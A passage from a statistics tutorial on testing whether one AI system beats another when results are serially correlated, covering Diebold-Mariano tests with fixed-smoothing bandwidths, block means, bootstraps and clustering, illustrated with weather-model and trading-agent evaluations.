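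Coroneo and Iacone (2015), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples*, isolated the effect of the critical values by testing the same statistic against normal and fixed-smoothing ones. They simulated 40 forecasts with errors correlated over five lags, which gives the loss differential a lag-one autocorrelation of about 0.25. With a Bartlett bandwidth of 3, the test rejected a true null 9.7% of the time with normal critical values and 6.1% with fixed-smoothing ones. Raising the bandwidth to 6 and adjusting the critical value to match lowered the rate to 4.9%. The original Diebold-Mariano test rejected a true null 19.6% of the time in the same setting.

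### Three tests, step by step

Three versions of the test apply this theory. They use the same DM statistic but differ in how they estimate σ² and where they get the critical value.

Lazarus, Lewis and colleagues recommend either of two. The Bartlett version keeps the familiar Newey-West formula:

- set M = 1.3 × √T and round up
- compute σ̂² with that formula, in which the autocovariance at lag k has a weight of 1 − k/M
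- reject equal expected loss if |DM| exceeds c(M/T)

The equal-weighted cosine version replaces the autocovariances with a set of slow waves:

- set B = 0.4 × T^(2/3) and round down
- for each j from 1 to B, compute Λ_j = √(2/T) × Σ d_t × cos[πj(t − 1/2)/T], summing over all episodes
- compute σ̂² as the average of the B values of Λ_j²
- compare |DM| with the critical value of a Student's t distribution with B degrees of freedom

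Each Λ_j measures how strongly the differentials follow a wave that completes j half-cycles over the run. The waves average zero, so the mean of d_t does not affect the Λ_j. If dependence fades within a small part of the run, the Λ_j are approximately independent normal variables with mean zero and variance σ². Another such variable, divided by the square root of the average of B of their squares, has by definition a t distribution with B degrees of freedom, so critical values can be read from standard t tables.

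Coroneo and Iacone (2020), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*, recommend a close relative for forecast comparisons. It gives equal weight to the lowest frequencies of the periodogram, a scheme known as the Daniell kernel:

- set m = T^(1/3) and round down
- for each j from 1 to m, compute C_j = Σ d_t × cos(2πjt/T) and S_j = Σ d_t × sin(2πjt/T)
- compute σ̂² = (1/m) × Σ (C_j² + S_j²) / T
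- compare |DM| with the critical value of a t distribution with 2m degrees of freedom

The degrees of freedom are 2m because each frequency contributes a sine and a cosine. Coroneo and Iacone prove that this t distribution also holds when the forecasts come from methods that re-estimate their parameters on a moving window, as in Giacomini and White's framework. The differentials need not all have the same distribution. For the Bartlett version, Coroneo and Iacone prefer M = √T, rounded down, which gives 14 instead of 19 for 200 episodes.

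For A and B, the Bartlett rule gives 18.4 and therefore M = 19. With the true autocovariances, the expected variance factor is 3.61:

- standard error = 0.0212 × √3.61 = 0.0403
- t = 0.07 / 0.0403 = 1.74
- critical value = 2.25

The test does not reject the null hypothesis, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.020 to 0.160. Sample autocovariances would give an average factor of 3.2 and a t of about 1.84, which is still too small to reject. The table compares the three tests for this example. The sizes and powers are again approximations, and the powers are for a true difference of 0.07.

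| Test | Setting for T = 200 | Typical DM | Critical value | Size | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartlett | M = 19 | 1.74 | 2.25 | 6% | 38% |
| Cosine | B = 13 | 1.7 | 2.16 | 6% | 36% |
| Periodogram | m = 5 | 1.7 | 2.23 | 5% | 34% |

An evaluator who knew the true standard error would have 38% power. Estimating it therefore reduces power only slightly here, although part of the Bartlett test's power comes from rejecting slightly too often.

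The rounding always gives more smoothing and a larger critical value, but it rarely matters much. Lazarus, Lewis and colleagues use 14 cosines for T = 200 in one simulation, apparently because the constant in their rule is closer to 0.41 before rounding. This changes the critical value only from 2.16 to 2.14.

Software can cause larger errors. Many packages ask for the number of lags L and use weights of 1 − k/(L + 1), so an evaluator who wants M = 19 has to enter 18. Most also print p-values based on a normal distribution, and the evaluator has to ignore them. *ForeComp* (Shin and Schor, 2026) describes an R package that runs all three tests on a column of loss differentials. *New package on SSC* announces the Stata package harreg, which uses the cosine estimator by default and always uses fixed-smoothing critical values.

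### How the bandwidth rules trade size for power

The constants 1.3 and 0.4 reflect a judgement about which errors matter more. Lazarus, Lewis and colleagues measure the excess size S, which is the false-positive rate minus 5%, and the power loss P. P is the largest shortfall in power compared with a test that uses the true long-run variance, after adjusting both tests to the same size. The rules minimize

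0.9 × S² + 0.1 × P²

for a first-order autoregression with coefficient 0.7. Because the terms are squared, one percentage point of excess size counts as much as three points of lost power.

The rules avoid both the high false-positive rate of a small bandwidth and the power loss of a very large one. In simulations with 200 observations and a coefficient of 0.7, the textbook choice of M = 5 with normal critical values lost only 3 points of power but had a false-positive rate of nearly 14%. Setting the bandwidth equal to the whole sample controlled false positives much better but lost 23 points of power.

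An evaluator who expects autocorrelation to fade more slowly can use the same formula with a different coefficient. For an autocorrelation of 0.9, the rules become M = 2.42 × √T and B = 0.18 × T^(2/3). With 200 episodes, they give M = 35 with a critical value of 2.49, or six cosines with a critical value of 2.45. A different loss function, which Sun proposed in a discussion of the article, gives M = 1.9 × √T and B = 0.3 × T^(2/3) even when the autocorrelation is 0.7. The default rules are therefore reasonable conventions rather than the only correct choice.

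No bandwidth can make both errors small when persistence is high. The 2021 paper by Lazarus and colleagues proves that for a two-sided 5% test of a mean, with normally distributed data and fixed-smoothing critical values, approximately

P × √(S/ω) ≥ 0.337 / T

For a first-order autoregression with positive coefficient ρ, ω equals 2ρ/(1 − ρ)². The bound covers kernel estimators, such as Bartlett's, and estimators built from waves. Tests that use ordinary t critical values have a slightly worse constant, 0.362.

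For A and B, ω is 7.5. If the evaluator accepts one percentage point of excess size, the power loss with 200 episodes is at least 4.6 points. With an autocorrelation of 0.9, ω is 180 and the power loss is at least 23 points. Doubling the number of episodes halves the minimum power loss.

Lazarus, Lewis and colleagues also tested their rules on more realistic data. They fitted a model to 207 US macroeconomic series, simulated samples of 200 observations from it and tested the mean of each series, which is mathematically the same task as a DM test. With normally distributed shocks, the size for 95% of the series was at most 6% with the cosine test, 8% with the Bartlett test and 16% with the textbook version. The power loss for 95% of the series was at most 8 points with either recommended test and 3 points with the textbook version. However, they had first filtered slow trends out of the series,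 and an evaluator cannot assume that loss differentials are free of slow drift.

The assumption of normality matters less than one might expect. In simulations by Lazarus, Lewis and colleagues, the trade-off between size and power stayed close to the theory when shocks were strongly skewed, and the cosine test did better than predicted when tails were very heavy. However, those shocks were continuous, while many agent evaluations use 0-or-1 losses, where a few failures can determine the result.

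The cosine rule may use too many cosines for large evaluations. With 10,000 episodes it gives 185, the fastest of which has a period of only 108 episodes. Müller suggested capping the number at 20, and Lazarus, Lewis and colleagues agreed in their reply that this makes sense. The cap raises the critical value only from 1.97 to 2.09, but it protects against dependence that lasts for hundreds of episodes. If the autocorrelation were 0.99, a test would reject a true null about a third of the time with 185 cosines and about 6% of the time with 20. The cap takes effect at about 380 episodes.

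### What changes in practice

Shin and Schor illustrate the difference with 40 quarters of US data, from 2007 to 2016. They use squared errors to compare the Survey of Professional Forecasters' estimates of current-quarter output growth with a benchmark that predicts no change. The table adds each test's 5% critical value.

| Test | DM statistic | Critical value | Rejects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original DM, h = 1 | 2.79 | 1.96 | yes |
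| With the Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold correction | 2.76 | 2.02 | yes |
| Newey-West, M = 4 | 2.24 | 1.96 | yes |
| Bartlett, M = 9, fixed-smoothing | 2.26 | 2.64 | no |
| Cosine, B = 4 | 1.83 | 2.78 | no |
| Periodogram, m = 3 | 1.98 | 2.45 | no |
| t-test on the means of five blocks | 2.15 | 2.78 | no |

The Newey-West and fixed-smoothing Bartlett statistics are almost equal, so the two tests disagree only because of their critical values. Shin and Schor suggest that size distortion may explain the three rejections, and advise trusting the other tests when the results disagree in this way.

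That is good advice about the strength of the evidence, but it doesn't mean that the survey was no better than the benchmark. With only 40 quarters, the four stricter tests have little power. Over the full 30 years from 1987 to 2016, Coroneo and Iacone found DM statistics of 4.47 with the Bartlett version and 5.21 with the periodogram version, both significant at the 5% level. The survey's advantage could have shrunk in the last decade, but it is at least as plausible that the conclusion drawn from the standard tests was correct, even though the evidence was too weak to support it.

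The same caution applies to Coroneo and Iacone's conclusion that the survey's predictive ability was "partially spurious". Their clearest example is the current-quarter unemployment forecast over the same 40 quarters. The statistic fell from 2.83 without autocovariances to 1.81 with a Bartlett bandwidth of 6, because the loss differential had a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.665. Most of this autocorrelation came from the no-change benchmark, whose errors had an autocorrelation of 0.698, compared with 0.258 for the survey's. The apparent significance over those 40 quarters was spurious, but the Bartlett test did find a significant advantage for the survey over all 120 quarters.

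Measuring how often each test errs requires a simulation, because the researcher must know whether the null hypothesis is true. Shin and Schor compared a forecast of zero with a rolling average of past values, and repeated each setting 5,000 times. They measured size by setting the true mean so that the two forecasts had equal expected squared error, and power by changing the length of the rolling window so that one forecast was better. The power they report is size-corrected, meaning that each test uses the critical value that gives it exactly 5% false positives in the simulation. The table shows average results for 75 forecasts in the design where the differentials remain correlated well beyond the forecast horizon h.

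| Test | Size, h = 1 | Size, h = 12 | Corrected power, h = 1 | Corrected power, h = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DM | 4.7% | 16.0% | 8.6% | 6.6% |
| Newey-West, short bandwidth | 5.9% | 12.7% | 10.4% | 7.6% |
| Bartlett, long bandwidth, normal critical values | 9.9% | 11.8% | 12.7% | 6.8% |
| Bartlett, long bandwidth, fixed-smoothing critical values | 4.4% | 5.2% | 12.7% | 6.8% |
| Cosine | 5.2% | 4.5% | 12.1% | 6.2% |

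The two long-bandwidth Bartlett tests use the same statistic, so their corrected power is identical and their sizes differ only because of the critical values. At h = 1, lengthening the bandwidth without changing the critical value made the size worse.

Shin and Schor conclude that fixed-smoothing tests lose no meaningful power. With 75 forecasts, all the tests had low power, so the comparison provides little support for this conclusion. The results for 1,000 forecasts are more convincing. At h = 1, corrected power was 75.1% for the original test, 80.6% for the Bartlett test and 81.2% for the cosine test. At h = 12, all three were between 60% and 63%.

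Corrected power also differs from the power an evaluator gets in practice, because nobody knows the corrected critical value for real data. Without the correction, at h = 12 and with samples of 75 forecasts, the original test rejected a false null about 19% of the time and the fixed-smoothing Bartlett test about 7%. The original test also rejected 16% of true nulls, so its higher rejection rate does not show that it is better at detecting real differences.

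The original test has good size at h = 1 because the correlation in this design, though long-lasting, doesn't inflate the variance of the mean much, so leaving out the autocovariances does little harm. This doesn't show that the test is reliable for comparing agents on consecutive episodes. Coroneo and Iacone's 2020 simulations are closer to the problem of A and B. They also used one-step forecasts, but the autocorrelation of the errors ranged from 0 to 0.8. At 0.8 with 120 forecasts, a test without autocovariances rejected a true null 13% of the time, while the fixed-smoothing tests stayed close to 5%.

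### Checking the bandwidth without choosing the result

ForeComp includes a plot that shows how much a conclusion depends on the bandwidth. For each bandwidth M in a grid, it computes the fixed-smoothing Bartlett test and marks whether the test rejects. It then fits a time-series model to the differentials, simulates series from the model, and estimates the excess size and power loss at that M. The resulting curve shows the tradeoff between bandwidths, since those with higher power also produce more false findings.

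In the 40-quarter example, the test rejects only at M = 1, 2 and 3. The default is 9, so a claim that the survey was more accurate would rest on bandwidths that ignore most of the autocorrelation. Shin and Schor's four-quarter-ahead unemployment forecasts give more stable results. For 1987 to 1996 the test rejects at every bandwidth in the grid, and for 1997 to 2006 it rejects only at M = 1.

The comparison of A and B is fragile in the same way. Using the true autocovariances, the test gives:

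- M = 1: t = 3.30, critical value 1.97
- M = 5: t = 2.04, critical value 2.03
- M = 6: t = 1.97, critical value 2.05
- M = 19: t = 1.74, critical value 2.25

B wins at every bandwidth up to 5 and at none above that. Someone who wanted B to win could report M = 5, cite the common formula that produces it, and even use the correct critical value for that bandwidth.

The evaluator should therefore fix the rule before looking at the result. Shin and Schor suggest that users can depart from the default in a principled way, depending on whether they care more about size or power. That works if they settle this preference before seeing the plot. A person who studies the plot and then picks a bandwidth at which the test rejects is in effect running a test that rejects whenever it would reject at any bandwidth. For A and B, such a test would have a false-positive rate of at least about a third, because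 M = 1 alone has that rate. A safer practice is to report the default test as the result and the plot as a check on it. If slow fading seems likely, the evaluator can estimate the persistence from a pilot run and choose a longer bandwidth before the main comparison.

The plot also cannot rule out a false rejection. If the test rejects at every bandwidth, the choice of M is not the cause, but the test may be rejecting too often at all of them. Near a unit root, even a bandwidth as long as the whole sample produces far too many false rejections. The plot's estimate of excess size can miss this problem because it relies on a fitted model, and models fitted to short runs tend to understate persistence.

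### Where these corrections stop working

Lazarus, Lewis and colleagues designed their rules for dependence no stronger than a first-order autoregression with coefficient 0.7, and excluded series near a unit root. Kiefer and Vogelsang had already found that size distortions grow at every bandwidth as serial correlation strengthens. The cosine test with 200 episodes and 13 waves would reject a true null roughly 14% of the time at an autocorrelation of 0.9, and 26% at 0.95, by the same large-sample approximation as for A and B.

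Dependence can be stronger than a modest lag-one autocorrelation suggests, as in the earlier example of a shared environment, where the true variance factor was ten. With 200 such episodes, the three tests at their default settings would reject a true null roughly 11% to 14% of the time. This is well below the 31% for a bandwidth of 5 with normal critical values, but still more than double the nominal rate. Using six cosines, the number the rule gives for an autocorrelation of 0.9, would lower the rate to about 8%. The evaluator would have to choose that setting in advance, from knowledge of how long conditions in the environment last, because the lag-one autocorrelation alone would suggest that the default is adequate.

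## Effective sample size, blocks and the bootstrap

Evaluators of AI weather models and trading agents often use corrections other than the HAC tests. Some fit an autoregression to the loss differentials and enlarge the standard error to match. Others average the differentials within long blocks and run a t-test on the averages, or resample whole blocks to estimate how much the mean varies. An autoregression uses the data efficiently, but only if it describes the dependence well. The block methods need no such model, but they need blocks much longer than the span of the dependence, and a run of 200 episodes may contain only a few blocks of that length.

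### Enlarging the standard error with an autoregression

Weather forecasters usually fit a second-order autoregression, which predicts each differential from the previous two:

- estimate the lag-one and lag-two autocorrelations of d_t, called r₁ and r₂
- compute φ₁ = r₁(1 − r₂) / (1 − r₁²) and φ₂ = (r₂ − r₁²) / (1 − r₁²)
- compute the variance factor F = (1 − φ₁r₁ − φ₂r₂) / (1 − φ₁ − φ₂)²
- multiply the ordinary standard error by √F, which amounts to replacing T with an effective sample size of T/F

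For A and B, the true autocorrelations of 0.6 and 0.36 give φ₁ = 0.6, φ₂ = 0 and F = 4, so t is 1.65, the same as with the correct standard error. But an evaluator has to estimate the autocorrelations. With 200 episodes, a first-order fit typically gives a coefficient of about 0.59, give or take 0.06, which puts F between 3.2 and 4.6. With a critical value of 1.96, this estimation error raises the size of the test to about 7%.

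The correction does much worse if the dependence has a different shape. In the earlier shared-environment example, r₁ is 0.45 and r₂ is 0.405, and the formula gives F = 4.4. This is better than the 2.6 from a first-order fit but less than half the true factor of 10, so the test would reject a true null about 19% of the time.

### Testing the correction with a placebo

A placebo comparison tests two runs of the same system against each other. Both runs have the same expected loss, so every significant difference is a false positive, and the evaluator can count how often the test produces one.

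Alan Geer of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) published such a comparison in 2016. He had reason to suspect the centre's significance tests, because when colleagues repeated a set of experiments after a compiler fix, a significant effect on seven-day forecasts moved from the northern hemisphere to the southern.

For the placebo, Geer changed only the number of parallel processors that ran the forecasting system. This changed the order in which the computer added numbers, and therefore the rounding errors. The atmosphere is chaotic, so the tiny differences soon grew into visibly different forecasts. Two and a half years of twice-daily forecasts gave him up to 1,885 pairs. He scored them mainly on the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, which reflects the positions of large highs and lows.

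Pairing removed most of the autocorrelation. For five-day forecasts in the northern hemisphere, the errors of a single system had an autocorrelation of 0.76 from one forecast to the next. The differences between two systems had an autocorrelation of 0.15 at lag one and 0.07 at lag two. These two values give F = 1.49, which enlarges the standard error by a factor of 1.22. A first-order model gives a factor of only 1.16, because it sets the lag-two autocorrelation to 0.15², or about 0.02.

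Geer then cut the placebo series into 31 stretches of 60 forecasts. With two hemispheres and two lead times, this gave him 124 roughly independent t-tests, of which about six should reject by chance. The ordinary t-test rejected 14 times, but only six times when he multiplied its standard error by 1.22.

This is good evidence that the correction helps, but 124 tests are too few to estimate the corrected test's size precisely. Six rejections are compatible with a true size anywhere from about 2% to 10%. At lead times of eight days or more, the autoregression also implied less enlargement than the placebo did, possibly because a second-order model misses small autocorrelations at long lags.

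Geer also tested a real change, removing one of seven similar satellite instruments, which raised five-day forecast errors by about 0.5%. The effect was clear over the whole period, with a corrected t-statistic of about 3.7. In the 60-forecast stretches, the uncorrected test found a significant effect in only 5 of 31, hardly more than the 3 of 31 for the placebo.

Two of his practical findings also apply to agents. Even with 360 forecasts, the estimated factor of 1.22 has a standard error of 0.09, so he recommended taking the autocorrelations from a long placebo series instead of from the evaluation. He also found that dropping forecasts to reduce the dependence makes the evaluation take longer. Detecting a 0.5% change takes 212 days with two forecasts a day, 327 days with one a day and 572 days with one every other day.

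An evaluator can run a placebo test by running an AI agent twice on the same episodes with different random seeds, cutting the results into stretches as long as the planned evaluation, and applying the planned test to each stretch. A high rejection rate shows that the test finds differences too often when there are none, but a low rate is less informative because two copies of an agent are equally sensitive to their surroundings. In the model of a shared environment, b_A − b_B is then zero, which removes the autocorrelation that comes from the surroundings. That autocorrelation returns when the agent is compared with a different agent. A placebo therefore suits comparisons between a system and a slightly modified version of it, like those at the ECMWF, but can greatly understate the false rejection rate for comparisons between unlike systems.

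### GraphCast against a physics-based forecast

In *GraphCast*, Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) compared Google DeepMind's AI weather model of the same name with HRES, the ECMWF's leading physics-based forecast, on 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. For each combination, they applied Geer's second-order correction to about 730 paired differences, from two forecasts a day throughout 2018.

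The correction multiplied the standard error by between 1.21 and 6.75, so the effective sample size ranged from 501 down to 16. The smallest factor is close to Geer's 1.22. The largest corresponds to F = 46, the variance factor of a first-order autoregression with a coefficient of 0.96.

The highest factors generally occurred at short lead times and high in the atmosphere. Geer had excluded the tropics, the stratosphere and the first few days of the forecast from his study. Lam and colleagues acknowledged that the autoregressive assumption doesn't hold exactly, and justified it by citing the ECMWF's experience, which doesn't cover the cases where the correction was largest.

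GraphCast's overall advantage doesn't depend on these details. It had the lower error on 90.3% of the combinations and a significantly lower error on 89.9%, so nearly every win was significant. For the height of the 500-hectopascal surface ten days ahead, t was −12.8 after the correction. The corrected variance would still have to be more than forty times too small for that result to lose significance.

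The choice of degrees of freedom can change the result of a close comparison. HRES was better at predicting the height of the 100-hectopascal surface two days ahead, with t = 2.01, an effective sample size of 38 and a reported p-value of 0.044. That p-value matches a t distribution with more than 700 degrees of freedom, which corresponds to the nominal sample size. With 37 degrees of freedom, based on the effective sample size, the p-value would be about 0.052, and the difference would no longer be significant at the 5% level.

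The design itself also added some dependence. At lead times of four days or more, the available HRES forecasts started six hours before and after each GraphCast forecast, so Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast's error with the average of the two neighbouring HRES errors. Each HRES forecast therefore entered two consecutive differentials. If all the errors were independent and equally variable, this overlap alone would give the differentials a lag-one autocorrelation of 1/6. A second-order autoregression accounts for nearly all of this dependence.

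Rowell and Kupssinskü (2026), in *Performance Evaluation of GraphCast for Medium-Range Weather Forecasting over Brazil*, used the same correction for an operational version of GraphCast. Their k is a variance factor, so they divide the sample size by k, whereas Lam and colleagues divide by k². They had 61 forecasts from each of four months, 244 in all, and assumed that different months were independent. For the 500-hectopascal surface over southern Brazil, the effective sample size was between 90 and 215. GraphCast was significantly better than HRES at 12, 48 and 168 hours, but not at 120 or 240.

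In July, GraphCast did much worse than HRES at 120 hours. Its error was larger by 26.0 on average, but the difference varied so much between forecasts (standard deviation 110.4) that the p-value was 0.16. Even a test that ignored autocorrelation would have given a p-value of about 0.07, so autocorrelation was not the main obstacle to significance.

Rowell and Kupssinskü argue that their skill score, the percentage difference in error, is a more powerful diagnostic because it pools every grid point of every forecast. But neighbouring grid points share the same weather systems, so counting every point overstates the amount of independent evidence. They also give no standard error for the skill score. The July deficit may well be real, and they offer a physical explanation for it, but one month of forecasts is not enough to confirm it.

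### A t-test on block means

An evaluator who doesn't want to model the autocorrelation can average it away. The economists Rustam Ibragimov and Ulrich Müller proposed a simple version in 2010:

- divide the run into q consecutive blocks of equal length
- compute the mean differential of each block
- run an ordinary t-test on the q means, with q − 1 degrees of freedom

The test requires the block means to be approximately normal and independent of one another. Episodes within a block can depend on each other in any way that leaves this approximately true. The blocks can have different variances, for example because an agent behaves more erratically in some periods than in others. Under these assumptions, a 5% test still rejects a true null at most 5% of the time.

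For A and B, with ten blocks of 20 episodes, the means of neighbouring blocks have a correlation of only 0.05. The block means typically have a standard deviation of about 0.127, so the test gives:

- standard error = 0.127 / √10 = 0.0402
- t = 0.07 / 0.0402 = 1.74
- critical value with 9 degrees of freedom = 2.26
- two-sided p-value of about 0.12

The test does not reject the null hypothesis, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.021 to 0.161. The t-statistic and critical value are almost the same as those of the Bartlett test with M = 19, but this calculation can be done in a spreadsheet.

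The table shows how block length affects the result. The sizes and powers are approximate, and the powers are calculated for a true difference of 0.07.

| Blocks | Episodes per block | Average variance factor (true: 4) | Critical value | Size | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 2.6 | 2.02 | 11% | 51% |
| 20 | 10 | 3.2 | 2.09 | 7% | 42% |
| 10 | 20 | 3.6 | 2.26 | 6% | 35% |
| 5 | 40 | 3.8 | 2.78 | 5% | 26% |
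| 2 | 100 | 3.9 | 12.71 | 5% | 11% |

Block length involves the same trade-off as bandwidth. Short blocks make the standard error too small, and long ones make it noisy, which reduces power. Part of the high power in the first row comes from rejecting the null too often.

Blocks need to be longer when dependence decays more slowly. In the shared environment with a variance factor of ten, a test on ten blocks of 20 episodes would reject a true null about 12% of the time, and a test on five blocks of 40 would do so about 7% of the time. As with the bandwidth, the evaluator has to fix the number of blocks before seeing the result.

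### Resampling whole blocks

A bootstrap estimates how much a statistic varies by recalculating it on many artificial samples drawn from the data. Drawing single episodes would destroy their order, so the moving block bootstrap draws stretches of consecutive episodes:

- choose a block length ℓ and list every stretch of ℓ consecutive differentials, T − ℓ + 1 in all
- draw T/ℓ stretches at random, with replacement, and join them into a new series
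- compute its mean
- repeat this thousands of times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the means as a 95% confidence interval

The test rejects equal expected loss if the bootstrap confidence interval for the mean loss difference excludes zero. In the moving block bootstrap, episodes near the start and end of the run appear in fewer blocks than the others. The circular version joins the end of the run to its beginning, so every episode is equally likely to appear. The stationary version also draws each block's length at random around a chosen average, so the joins between blocks are not evenly spaced. All three assume that the original series is stationary and weakly dependent, and that the blocks are long enough to preserve most of the dependence.

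The bootstrap is closely related to the Newey-West estimator. Two episodes k apart in the original run stay together in a block about 1 − k/ℓ of the time and otherwise end up unrelated. The variance of the bootstrap means therefore weights the autocovariance at lag k by about 1 − k/ℓ, as a Newey-West estimate with bandwidth ℓ does. With ℓ = 20 and the true autocovariances of A and B, the standard error is 0.0404 and the interval runs from about −0.009 to 0.149.

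This interval is narrower than the one from block means because, like a Newey-West test with a critical value of 1.96, it ignores noise in the variance estimate. For A and B, the size is therefore about 10%. Drawing 10,000 bootstrap samples instead of 1,000 doesn't help, since they all reuse the same 200 differentials. An evaluator can do better by computing a t-statistic in each bootstrap sample, equal to the sample's mean minus the original mean, divided by the sample's own standard error. The critical values then come from the distribution of these t-statistics.

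Choosing the block length that estimates the variance most accurately doesn't solve the problem either. That length grows with the cube root of T and is about ten for A and B, which again gives the test a size of about 10%.

### How long is long enough?

The evaluation of ASTRA, an AI weather model from Seoul National University, is a well-documented example of choosing a block length. In *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution with two-sided transport attention*, Choi and Hong (2026) compared ASTRA with GenCast, a Google DeepMind model that also produces a range of possible forecasts. They started forecasts twice a day throughout 2020, 732 starts in all, and scored them with the CRPS, a loss that penalizes a range of forecasts for lying far from the outcome or for being too wide. They ran a circular block bootstrap with 10,000 resamples and blocks of 14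 consecutive starts, or seven days.

The choice of seven days was justified by the autocorrelation of the log ratio of the two models' losses. Across 569 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time, the median autocorrelation was 0.31 at lag 2 and 0.003 at lag 14.

This is a useful check, but blocks must be considerably longer than the lag at which autocorrelation disappears. Each join between blocks separates episodes that were close neighbours, and shorter blocks create more joins. For A and B, the autocorrelation is about 0.006 at lag ten, yet blocks of ten episodes capture only 3.25 of the variance factor of 4. If ASTRA's differentials followed a first-order autoregression with a lag-two autocorrelation of 0.31, blocks of 14 would capture about 3.1 out of 3.5. The intervals would be about 6% too narrow, and a nominal 5% test would have a size of roughly 7%.

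Choi and Hong's second check is therefore more convincing. They doubled the block length to 14 days, and the conclusion about the CRPS stayed the same in 555 of the 569 comparisons with GenCast.

They also measured the value of pairing. For forecasts on the finest grid, they had only GenCast's published averages, so they resampled ASTRA's losses alone and widened the intervals slightly. On a coarser grid, they recalculated GenCast's loss for each start and resampled the two models together. The paired intervals there were typically 36% as wide as the unpaired ones, so an evaluator would need nearly eight times as many forecasts to get the same precision without pairing. Any reasonable change in block length would have a much smaller effect.

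From day 3 onwards on the coarser grid, ASTRA was significantly better on 168 of 500 combinations and GenCast on four. Choi and Hong point out that two equally good models would each win about 12.5 by chance. That average is right for tests with the correct size, but the number of chance wins can vary widely around it, because a spell of weather that happens to favour one model affects many neighbouring altitudes and lead times. Geer estimated that the medium-range scores for both hemispheres amount to about four independent tests. The count of 168 is still evidence for ASTRA, but weaker evidence than it would be if the 500 tests were independent.

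Forecasts further ahead need longer blocks. *Long-Range Distillation* (Martin, Brenowitz and colleagues, 2025) compared AI forecasts of weekly temperature four weeks ahead with the ECMWF's. It also reported confidence intervals from bootstrapping over evaluation dates in a simulated climate. Four-week forecasts made less than about a month apart overlap, so their errors can be correlated, and resampling dates one at a time is safe only if the dates are far enough apart. The comparison with the ECMWF covered 2018 to 2022, which is long enough for only about 60 forecasts that don't overlap.

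### Independent clusters

Cutting one long run into blocks always leaves some dependence between neighbouring blocks. Where possible, it is better to group episodes so that the groups, usually called clusters, are independent of each other. Conversations with different users can form separate clusters, as can simulations that each start from a fresh state with newly drawn conditions. The evaluator averages the differentials within each cluster and runs a t-test on the averages, as with blocks.

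The dependence within a cluster can then be arbitrarily strong. Even a random walk does not distort the test's size if it restarts in every cluster, but no block length can correct for one long random walk. Evaluating agents that learn may therefore require several independent streams.

Episodes whose results depend on each other have to be in the same cluster. Schessl's 202 conversations came from only five users, and if users differ in how they affect the two systems, the episodes should be clustered by user rather than by conversation. Five clusters leave four degrees of freedom and a critical value of 2.78. Software that clusters the standard error but still uses 1.96 would reject a true null at least 12% of the time, even with equally large clusters. Bootstrapping the clusters doesn't help much, because five clusters can be drawn from five with replacement in only 126 ways, ignoring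 order.

The four months of forecasts over Brazil raise a similar problem. At 120 hours, the mean difference over the four months was −3.8, slightly in GraphCast's favour, but July's was +26.0, so the other three months averaged about −14. Rowell and Kupssinskü's pooled test applies only to the average over those four months. A claim about other years would have to allow for differences between months, and a t-test on four monthly averages has a critical value of 3.18 at the 5% level.

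### Trades, days and weeks

Trading agents often open several positions on the same day, and a single market move can determine the outcome of all of them. Evaluators therefore increasingly cluster trades by day. In *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026) studied four agents built by their own company, Hygentra. The agents closed 2,627 cryptocurrency positions between February and August 2026, most of them simulated against live prices. The researchers resampled blocks of days in their bootstrap and clustered regression standard errors by day.

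The published averages allow a rough check of the trade-level evidence. An agent's hit rate, average win and average loss set a lower limit on the standard deviation of its returns, because they leave out the variation among wins and among losses. Based on that limit, the last column of the table shows the largest t-statistic each agent could have if its trades were independent.

| Agent | Trades | Active days | Median holding time | Mean return per trade | Largest possible t |
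|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | 1,507 | 163 | 2.9 hours | −0.043% | −1.6 |
| Agent-2 | 178 | 82 | 57.1 hours | +0.836% | 2.4 |
| Agent-3 | 349 | 72 | 4.3 hours | +0.028% | 0.4 |
| Agent-4 | 593 | 109 | 5.0 hours | +0.062% | 1.3 |

Only Agent-2's profit could be significant at the trade level, and inflating the variance by a factor of about 1.5 would remove that significance. Agent-2 averaged 2.2 trades per active day. If every active day had that many, a correlation of about 0.4 between trades on the same day would inflate the variance by that much. Such a correlation is plausible because 76% of Agent-2's trades were bets on falling prices, and a general rise in the market would hurt most of them together. A trade-level test could then find a significant profit where a day-level test would not. Naja and colleagues say that their trade-level results do not prove a lasting edge.

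Even daily clusters are too short for Agent-2. It typically held a position for more than two days, so many trades that closed on consecutive days had been open at the same time. Weekly clusters would be safer, and the study period contains 28 weeks. Daily clusters are more reasonable for the other three agents, which usually closed a position within a few hours, although volatile markets can still make neighbouring days similar.

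The choice of unit can also change what the average measures. Suppose an agent gains 1% on its only trade one day and loses 0.2% on each of ten trades the next. Its mean return per trade is about −0.09%, but the average of its two daily means is +0.4%, because averaging per trade gives busy days more weight. Before choosing a standard error, the evaluator should decide which average matters, ideally by considering how the agent would allocate real money.

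An evaluator usually cannot pair individual trades in a DM test of two trading agents, because the agents trade at different times and make different numbers of trades. The natural differential is the difference between their losses over the same day or week, where an agent that held no position has a loss of zero.

Some events last longer than any practical cluster. Between 13 and 25 August, a configuration error disabled the part of Hygentra's system that closes positions at their preset limits. All trades from this period share that fault, so counting them as thirteen independent days would overstate the evidence about how the agents behave without the fault. Naja and colleagues report their results under three treatments of the outage, which is more informative than a single standard error.

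## Sequential tests that allow arbitrary dependence

The corrections described so far require either dependence that fades well within the run or independent clusters of episodes. Confidence sequences and e-processes remain valid under any form of dependence, and the evaluator can check the results after every episode and stop at any point. However, their intervals are wider, and they cover the two systems' expected performance on the episodes that took place, given what had happened before each one, rather than the long-run comparison in the DM test.

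### Betting against the null

Both tools test a hypothesis by betting against it. Take as the null hypothesis that, whatever has happened so far, A's expected loss on the next episode is no higher than B's, and suppose that every differential d_t lies between −1 and 1. A bettor who doubts the null starts with 1 unit of money and chooses a stake λ_t between 0 and 1 before each episode. The episode then multiplies the bettor's wealth by

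1 + λ_t × d_t

With a stake of 0.5, a differential of 0.2 raises wealth by 10% and one of −0.2 lowers it by 10%. If the null is true, no bet has a positive expected gain, so expected wealth never exceeds 1.

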